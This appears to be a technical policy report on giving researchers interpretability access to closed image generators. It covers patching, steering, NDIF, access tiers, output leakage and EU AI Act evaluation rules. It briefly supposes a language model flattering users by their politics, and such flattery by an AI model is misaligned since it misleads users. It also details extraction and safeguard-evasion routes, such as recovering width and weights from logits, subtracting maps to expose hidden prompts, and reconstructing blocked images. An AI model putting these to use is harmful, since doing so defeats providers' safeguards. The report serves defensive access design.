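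The method replaces the weights of all heads at once, so it shows that attention as a whole affects layout, but not that any particular map does. It should work with many newer designs. Some of Imagen's layers apply attention to the prompt and image together, and in those layers the method changes only the weights on the prompt. In a row-by-row generator, however, the original weights would fit the new image less and less well once its tokens differed from the original's.

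### Inserting one picture's activations into another

The 2025 experiments that Schaerf describes also used a form of patching, inserting a whole layer's activations from one picture's run into another's at every step. They found separate layers for structure, content and surface.

The older designs have an encoder that shrinks the image grid, a narrow middle part, and a decoder that enlarges the grid. The most influential layers were late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the middle and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the decoder in Kandinsky. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which use transformers, some layers were also more influential than others. The closed model's interface therefore has to let researchers search across depths for the most influential layers.

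No single layer determined the whole picture in any of these models. One reason is that the older designs have shortcuts from encoder to decoder, so information can bypass a patched layer. A patch with no effect doesn't prove that the information in that layer is unimportant. Because the experiments switched activations at every step, they can't show when a layer has its effect.

### Three changes that would be enough

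Arbitrary patches would be the most useful option for researchers, but the three findings under test need only a short list of changes:

| Permitted change | In a diffusion model | In an autoregressive model | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one prompt word at chosen layers | During chosen steps | From a chosen position or grid onward | Words map to regions, and layout settles early |
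| Add a vector at one layer | At chosen patches and steps | At chosen patches, as the generator produces them | Researchers can steer named features |
| Force one image token | Overwrite one patch of the latent instead | Replace the token after the program draws it | Layout settles early |

To replace "red", the provider also encodes the prompt with "green" in its place, and has the cube's patches use that version at the chosen layers. The provider should swap the vectors for the whole prompt, because the vector for "cube" may already contain information about "red". LoCo's prompt swap worked in much the same way. The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, as in Huang's LlamaGen-XL pairs. If the cube turns green and the sphere stays blue, the cube's color depended on the prompt vectors its patches used at those layers.

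The researcher can use the same operation to test layout by replacing "left" with "right" partway through. Suppose the cube ends up on the right in 95 percent of pictures when the swap happens at the start, but in only 5 percent when it happens a quarter of the way through. That would mean the word has almost no influence on the cube's position by then. This test complements restarting from a saved state, which shows when the position settles but not which word it depends on.

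Adding a vector means

h ← h + α · |h| · v

where v has length 1 and α sets the strength, so α = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream. The provider can calculate v as the average difference between activations for "red" and "green" prompts, or take it from a sparse autoencoder feature. A random vector of the same length is the natural control.

This operation works for color but works poorly for layout. When Huang added a single direction at every position in the sequence to swap two objects or add another, the image collapsed. One vector can't move the cube to the right and the sphere to the left, because it pushes every position the same way.

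Forcing a token requires a codebook. A generator with a diffusion head doesn't have one, so the provider can replace the finished content of one patch instead. In a next-scale generator, the provider can replace a token in a coarse grid. The replacement should come from another picture that the provider has just generated for the same researcher, because researchers who could submit their own tokens could enter the start of a memorized training image and let the model complete it.

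For any of these changes, the provider also has to state whether it altered the run with the prompt, the run without it, or both. Unless stated otherwise, Huang changed only the run with the prompt. Guidance multiplies that run's prediction by w, so a direct change to the prediction becomes w times as large before it affects the image.

### Why early changes compound

In an autoregressive generator, a changed token becomes part of the input for every token after it. Changing the token at position 16 of 256 can therefore affect 240 later tokens, compared with 16 for a change at position 240. Suppose the early change gives each of the next 100 tokens a 2 percent chance of coming out differently. The chance that all 100 stay the same is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and each token that does change can cause more changes.

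A diffusion model also carries an early change forward. But unlike a row-by-row generator, which never returns to a finished patch, the denoiser processes the whole picture again at every step, so later steps can correct a small disturbance.

Huang says this is probably why early edits matter so much in Janus-Pro, but did not measure attention directly. In one experiment, Huang took 183 prompts that the model had drawn incorrectly and tried to repair each picture by changing a short stretch of the model's internal states. The success rate was 33 percent for the earliest stretch and 2 percent for the latest.

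Forced tokens can also give the model input unlike anything it saw in training. During training, the generator usually predicts each piece of a real picture from the real pieces before it, but during generation it predicts from pieces it has produced itself. *Parallel Rollout Approximation for Pixel-Space Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) explains that this mismatch can make errors accumulate even without interference. A strange picture after an early patch may therefore reflect the model's poor handling of unfamiliar input rather than the role of the value the researcher changed.

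Control patches should be at the same point in the sequence as the real ones, since a random patch near the bottom of the image has fewer later tokens to affect. The provider can also measure the direct effect separately by scoring the unpatched image's tokens with the patched network, much as for the log-ratios. Differences can't build up from one token to the next because the image stays the same.

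### How NNsight and NDIF run such experiments

Researchers can already run patches like these on models hosted elsewhere. NNsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing a model's internal values, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs NNsight experiments on shared computers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the process:

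1. The researcher writes code that specifies which values to read, what to do with them, and where to put the results.
2. NNsight turns the code into an *intervention graph*, a list of operations with links to the places in the model where values come out or go back in.
3. NDIF combines these operations with the model's own computation and runs both on its servers.
4. It returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

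For the cube, the graph would copy vectors from the red run into the green run and save the finished picture. The vectors would never leave the server, which also saves time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found NDIF much faster for patching than Petals, an older system that sends the internal values to the researcher's computer for editing and then back.

In June 2025, NDIF (2025) announced a version of the software that lets users run any code inside an experiment. According to the documentation for version 0.6.2 (NDIF, *nnsight*), the library now captures the user's code and runs it alongside the model, pausing the code whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. The library still discards anything the user doesn't save. Arbitrary code is more convenient for researchers, but a closed provider would find a graph of known operations easier to check.

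NDIF serves mainly language models. Its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, features Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-j-6b and one image generator, the diffusion model FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* also mentions DeepSeek-R1 models. *PatchLens* (2026), a browser tool that teaches patching to non-experts, also uses NDIF, and its menu ranges from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

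Access is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. A team could therefore patch FLUX.1-Schnell through NDIF and Janus-Pro on its own machines, using largely the same code. But FLUX.1-Schnell is designed to generate a picture in one to four steps, so it's a poor choice for studying when the layout settles.

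### What a closed provider would have to restrict

All of these models have public weights, so NDIF has no architecture to hide. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt the same approach for closed models and consider it technically feasible. NDIF already blocks direct access to the weights and accepts only approved operations, but these limits are meant to keep users from interfering with one another, and a closed provider would need much tighter ones.

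Users of NNsight can print a model's structure, check the size of its vectors, compute gradients and save any activation. A closed provider would have to remove all these functions and return only the finished picture and perhaps a few measurements, such as the cube's redness. It would also have to ban edits that persist after a run.

If users can write any value anywhere, they could get around a ban on saving activations by copying them into the latent and reading them from the finished image. With the three permitted changes, the provider does the copying itself, between places it has chosen.

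Even specifying depth as a percentage can reveal the number of layers. If a model has 40 layers, each covers 2.5 percent of the depth, so patches at 50 and 51 percent may produce identical pictures because both fall on the same layer. Someone who patched at every half percent could estimate the number of layers by counting the distinct pictures. Offering only ten fixed depths prevents this.

Changing internal values poses a greater safety risk than read-only outputs because it can weaken refusals and other safe behavior that a company has trained into its model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that access to internals may help people exploit a model's vulnerabilities. Separate filters on the prompt and the finished picture still work if researchers can't alter them too, but an altered run may produce unusual pictures on which the company has never tested its filters.

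The provider should accept only operations from its fixed list, using words and vectors it has approved, and preferably only on a public set of harmless prompts like the 144 versions of the cube. It should log every change with the resulting picture, and release nothing until that picture passes the output check. The provider can also use the log to compare altered runs with unaltered ones. If the filter blocks 2 percent of the pictures after a certain change and almost none without it, the provider should suspend that change until someone has reviewed the blocked pictures.

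## Who gets which outputs, and in what combination

The full cube study needs unfinished images, word maps, log-ratios, activations and patches, all from the same version of the model. A provider has to decide who may have each of these and which combinations one person may have.

### What researchers said they needed

For their 2023 report proposing dedicated research APIs, Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 AI safety papers by the access they used and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 25 papers on interpretability relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine studied open models, and two used a mixture.

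The interviewees agreed that interpretability needs more access than other research. One said that "at least at our current level of understanding, you'd need everything". They disagreed about whether an interface could provide that access without revealing the model. One thought researchers could map where a model stores something without seeing the actual numbers. Another expected any such interface to reveal a lot about the architecture, including the number and size of its parts.

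Both seem right, for different kinds of work. The cube study has three questions that researchers fixed in advance, so a provider can compute the answers and discard the rest. Someone exploring a model without a hypothesis can't specify in advance what to keep.

Bucknall and Trager left internal values out of the API they recommended, because the values were sensitive and the methods immature. Their API would offer logits, a choice of sampling methods, stable versions, fine-tuning (further training on the customer's data), families of related models and information about the model. With logits, a researcher could compute log-ratios for a generator that uses a codebook, but most of the cube study would still be impossible.

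Missing information was also a common complaint. In one case in the report, an author attributed a language model's odd behavior to a training method, then learned after publication that the method had not been used on that model. Someone who mistakes a diffusion model for one that generates images row by row could make the same kind of mistake.

### Whether finished pictures are enough

Auditors call access *black-box* if they can only send inputs and look at outputs, and *white-box* if they can examine and change everything. *Grey-box* access is anything in between. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box tests miss rare failures, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Auditors also can't use these tests to examine a system's parts separately. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.5 have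 this problem because they combine blocked requests with blocked pictures.

One of their examples is a language model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor with black-box access can look for cases of this, but finding none is weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. If no classifier could tell the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence, though still not proof.

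*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum. Black-box tests measure the system as people use it, work for any architecture, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access.

The outputs a researcher needs from an image generator depend on the question. Pictures are enough to measure how often the generator puts the cube on the wrong side. They are also enough for the restart test, but no ordinary black-box API has the controls to run it. Adding controls can therefore make an interface much more useful, even if it returns no new kind of data.

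### Three levels of access

The most detailed scheme so far is by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate matters, then combines them into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, including from versions with fewer safeguards | Hidden system prompt, broad facts about training, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
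| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning and filter responses | Also generation settings and internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also full logits, activations and gradients | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could feasibly provide AL2 today, but they report that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Even the time requirement is ambitious, since two outside teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model.

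They acknowledge that log-probabilities can reveal a model's width and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct its weights. They think companies can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs, on-site work and interfaces that keep the weights on their own servers.

This literature is mostly about language models, and Charnock and colleagues focus on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Bucknall and Trager say that their list of access types only partly applies to systems other than language models. But the mathematics of the leaks carries over, because it depends on the transformer, not on whether the tokens stand for words or image patches.

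The access levels fit image generators less well. They place log-probabilities below activations, but raw scores can reveal the model's width after one or two pictures, while a similarity matrix computed from activations for a fixed list of prompts reveals far less. How much an output reveals therefore depends more on its form than on which part of the model it comes from.

AL1 also includes models without safety training and the option to switch filters off. An image generator's output can itself be harmful, and sexual images of children are illegal to make or possess in many countries, even for testing. Researchers who study cubes and spheres don't need an unfiltered model, so an interface for interpretability can omit both.

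### What providers stand to lose

Copying is the most obvious concern. Bucknall and Trager write that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate a model's weights without much difficulty. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. That is a good argument about a few auditors under contract, but it doesn't apply to thousands of anonymous API customers.

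Staff time may be the more practical obstacle. Someone at the provider would have to write the reduction code, adapt it to each new architecture, and answer researchers' questions. Commonly used fast attention programs never store the full table of attention weights, so the provider would also need a slower version that does. The extra computing for log-ratios is modest by comparison. Scoring 2,880 pictures eleven times each takes 31,680 passes, but generating one picture of 4,096 tokens in a row-by-row model takes 4,096 smaller passes.

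*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that a proposed European requirement to give evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access goes far beyond current norms, under which companies give selected assessors access under strict confidentiality rules. The objection is reasonable against unlimited access for everyone who asks, but has less force against a short list of outputs that the provider computes itself.

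The risk that people will use the outputs to get around safeguards is harder to address. A confidentiality agreement may deter a university researcher, but not someone who has lied about who they are.

### How much data each output contains

Take a hypothetical generator with 40 layers, 32 attention heads per layer, a width of 4,096, 4,096 image tokens, 100 prompt tokens and a codebook of 16,384 entries. It stores each value in two bytes and makes pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. One pass over one picture produces:

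| Output | Number of values | Raw size | Reduced form | Reduced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from patches to prompt | 40 × 32 × 4,096 × 100 = 524 million | 1.05 GB | Ten 16-by-16 word maps | 5 kB |
| Attention between patches | 40 × 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 21.5 billion | 43 GB | None needed | 0 |
| Logits | 4,096 × 16,384 = 67 million | 134 MB | Ten 16-by-16 log-ratio maps | 5 kB |
| Activations at one layer | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million | 34 MB | 200 projected numbers, averaged over the cube | 400 bytes |
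| One partial decode | 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3.1 million | 3.1 MB (one byte per value) | A picture 128 pixels wide | 49 kB |

Activations from all 40 layers would take up 1.34 GB.

For a diffusion model, the logits row does not apply, and the attention and activation figures grow with the number of steps. Over 50 steps, attention to the prompt takes up 52 GB and activations at one layer take up 1.7 GB. Both figures double if the provider saves both the run with the prompt and the run without it.

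A row-by-row generator processes each position once, so its figures increase only with guidance, which doubles them. Its attention between patches is about half the size shown because no patch can attend to later ones. A next-scale generator also has tokens from its coarse grids, which bring the total to about 2.7 times the number in the final grid in the model by Tian and colleagues.

For the 2,880 pictures in the cube study, raw attention to the prompt takes up 3 TB with a single pass per picture, and 302 TB with 50 steps and both guidance runs. The word maps take up 15 MB in both cases, because the provider averages over steps before sending them.

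Even a small file can reveal a hidden instruction. An instruction of 100 words takes up less than 1 kB, so it would easily fit into a set of word maps. The maps protect it only because calculating them discards most of the information about it.

### Two safe outputs can be unsafe together

A provider has to approve outputs in combination, because together they can reveal more than each does alone. The simplest example is the output matrix W. Logits alone reveal it only up to an unknown transformation, and the final vectors alone don't reveal it at all, but someone with both can solve for it exactly.

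In the earlier example with a width of 2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) produced the logits (1, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), which are the columns of W. With a width of 4,096, an outsider needs 4,096 independent vectors and their logits to recover W, and one or two pictures could supply them.

Casper and colleagues argue that someone could probably learn little from a small subset of a model's weights, but may be able to reconstruct the parameters from certain products of weights and activations. A ban on sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect the parameters. They suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone settle the dispute.

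Reduced forms that each hide a model's width can reveal it when combined. Suppose a model has a width of 1,024, and the provider returns scores for a fixed set of 1,000 tokens, along with 200 projected numbers from the same final vectors. The rank of the scores stops at 1,000, and the rank of the projected numbers stops at 200. An outsider who puts the two side by side has 1,200 numbers for every position, and their rank stops at 1,024, which is the width. To prevent this, the provider has to count all the numbers it calculates linearly from the same vector, across all outputs and all customers, and keep the total below the width.

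*Hidden prompts* can leak by subtraction. Suppose the word maps show that a patch gives the user's words a share of 0.20, and a separate map shows that it gives the whole prompt, including hidden text, 0.50. The difference of 0.30 must belong to markers and text the user didn't write, and a map of that difference hints at the hidden instruction. The provider can avoid this by leaving hidden text out of both calculations, so that the shares of the user's words and the picture add up to one.

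Several outputs combined can reveal roughly what a blocked picture shows. A 16-by-16 map for the word "person" is only a blob, and the probabilities of eight color groups in each cell amount to a tiny eight-color picture. Together they form a labeled sketch, and an open image model could fill in the details. The interface therefore has to hold back even outputs that look harmless until the final check.

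### Budgets, vetting and where the analysis runs

Most of these attacks need fewer pictures than the research does, so a limit on the number of requests can't prevent them without also blocking the research. The cube study takes 2,880 pictures, while finding the width from raw logits takes about two, and testing whether a collection was in the training data can take as few as four. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the reduced forms.

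Budgets help more against people who search for prompts that evade filters, because the search requires trying many wordings. By comparison, the cube study uses only 144 prompts. The provider should therefore limit the number of *different prompts* more tightly than the number of pictures. It should also assume that customers pool their results, because with a limit per account, ten cooperating accounts get ten times the limit.

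For the more sensitive outputs, Bucknall and Trager propose giving deeper access only to researchers the provider has reason to trust, with an independent board deciding on applications. They acknowledge that fair criteria would be hard to set. One difficulty is that many researchers work for competitors. Private firms produced 37 of the 66 papers in their sample, but this overstates firms' share of the field because the search started from the publications of five AI organizations.

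Confidentiality agreements also conflict with publication. If a provider tells a researcher in confidence that its generator works row by row, the researcher can interpret the results but may not be able to explain them in a paper. A provider that wants its model to appear in published comparisons has to make basic facts like this public.

Another option is for researchers to send their code to the model's host to run, as they do with NDIF for open models. Casper and colleagues describe a version for closed models, in which auditors get complete access to a mock model, write their code on it, and submit the code to run on the real one. Open generators could serve as the mock models. A researcher would develop the cube test on Stable Diffusion and Janus-Pro, and the provider would check the code and run it on its own servers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 is a commercial precedent,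 since it let customers retrain the model without seeing its weights.

Auditors whose research needs the raw values can work on-site in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. On-site access is expensive, but it suits open-ended exploration better than any fixed interface.

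A *secure enclave* is a sealed area of a computer that runs an agreed program while keeping the data inside hidden, even from the computer's owner. It could hold the provider's weights and the researcher's code and release only the agreed results. Researchers would then no longer have to trust the provider's account of how it calculated a map. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which all parties still had to be online simultaneously, and they expect that such tools must become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. An enclave also doesn't make the results safer to release, because raw logits reveal the model's width wherever the program runs.

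OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details such as the scores the filters assigned. This is the closest example in the survey to a pilot with closed models. It shows that companies will share some sensitive internals with a few trusted testers, but filter scores are very different from a generator's activations.

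The interface has to protect evaluators as well as the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) considers safeguards for both. A public list of 144 prompts limits what outsiders can extract, but it also lets the provider tune its model to those prompts. One solution is to fix the model version first and then draw the colors and shapes at random from a larger set. Everyone would get the same list, and the provider couldn't prepare for it.

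### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, but not ordinary researchers, a right to this kind of access. Under the current text on the Commission's *Article 92* page, if the information its AI Office has gathered is insufficient, the office may evaluate a *general-purpose AI model* to check whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and can fine a provider that refuses access.

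The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what access can cover, including source code, weights and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That wording seems to cover both reading and patching activations. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Appointed experts must be independent and keep what they see confidential.

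Image generators can fall under these rules. Under the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model qualifies only if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models that can do only a narrow task, such as enlarging images, are excluded. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the threshold is only indicative.

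The hypothetical generator would probably qualify. It has about 8 billion weights by the formula for a typical transformer (12 · 4,096² · 40). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb, and each training picture has about 4,200 tokens including its caption. The model would therefore use roughly 2 · 10¹⁴ operations per picture and cross the threshold after about 490 million pictures, counting repeats.

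For the stricter systemic-risk duties, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities above 10²⁵ operations, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. The hypothetical generator would need 49 billion pictures to reach that threshold. A generator built into a large language model, as OpenAI said GPT-4o's was, could pass it because of the model's text training. It's unclear whether OpenAI's current image models are built that way.

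This distinction matters for the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues argue that their three levels match the three standards in the code's definition of "appropriate", though they concede that the code is open to interpretation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

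The chapter mentions sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images among the risks that companies should consider. But the four risks it requires every signatory to assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Assessing these four gives an evaluator little reason to test whether the colour "red" settles after the position "left" as an image is generated.

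Copyright rules might give the AI Office grounds to evaluate a closed image generator. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training content, whether or not the model poses systemic risks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August 2026 the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published one. If their answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the models. Its experts could then score a photographer's pictures with a model to test whether they were in the training data. Providers should keep this scoring function from ordinary customers, so it makes sense to reserve it for official evaluators.

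Regulators also have other reasons to examine image generators. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or sexual images of children. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January, under a different law, over images made with its Grok tool. Checking compliance with the ban mostly requires finished images and filter tests. The evaluators also have limited capacity, since their unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Researchers who want to compare generators will therefore depend mainly on what companies agree to offer.

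### A specification

The table below assigns each output to one of four groups. *Anyone* means the public. *Registered researchers* have proved their identity and accepted terms of use. *Vetted researchers* have also signed a contract and had a particular project approved. *Official evaluators* act under legal powers such as Article 92. Any output that comes from a particular picture is subject to the final check on that picture.

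| Output | Finding it tests | Smallest useful form | Main leak | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the generator | Needed for all three | Type, order, steps, guidance and exact version | Architecture | Anyone |
| Text the generator received | Needed for all three | The rewritten prompt, with a note if hidden text was added | Rewriting rules | Registered researchers |
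| Partial decodes | When layout becomes visible | Four pictures, 128 pixels wide, at fixed points | Nearly finished copies of blocked pictures | Registered researchers |
| Restarts from a saved state | Layout settles early | Finished pictures only | Order of production | Registered researchers |
| Attention to prompt words | Words map to regions | One 16-by-16 contribution map per user's word | Hidden prompt text | Registered researchers |
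| Codebook scores or denoising error | Words map to regions | Two rounded log-ratio totals, for the cube and the sphere | Width and training images, if raw | Registered researchers for the totals; official evaluators for raw scores |
| Similarity of activations | Whether models represent prompts alike | One matrix for a shared list of 144 prompts | Little beyond a lower limit on the width | Anyone |
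| Activations for probes | Layout settles before it is visible | 200 projected numbers per picture | Hidden prompt text | Vetted researchers |
| Changes to internal values | Named features can be steered; words cause what the maps show | Finished pictures from a fixed list of changes | Weakened safeguards | Vetted researchers |
| Scores for uploaded pictures | None of the three; tests for training data | One result for a whole collection | Whose work the company trained on | Official evaluators |
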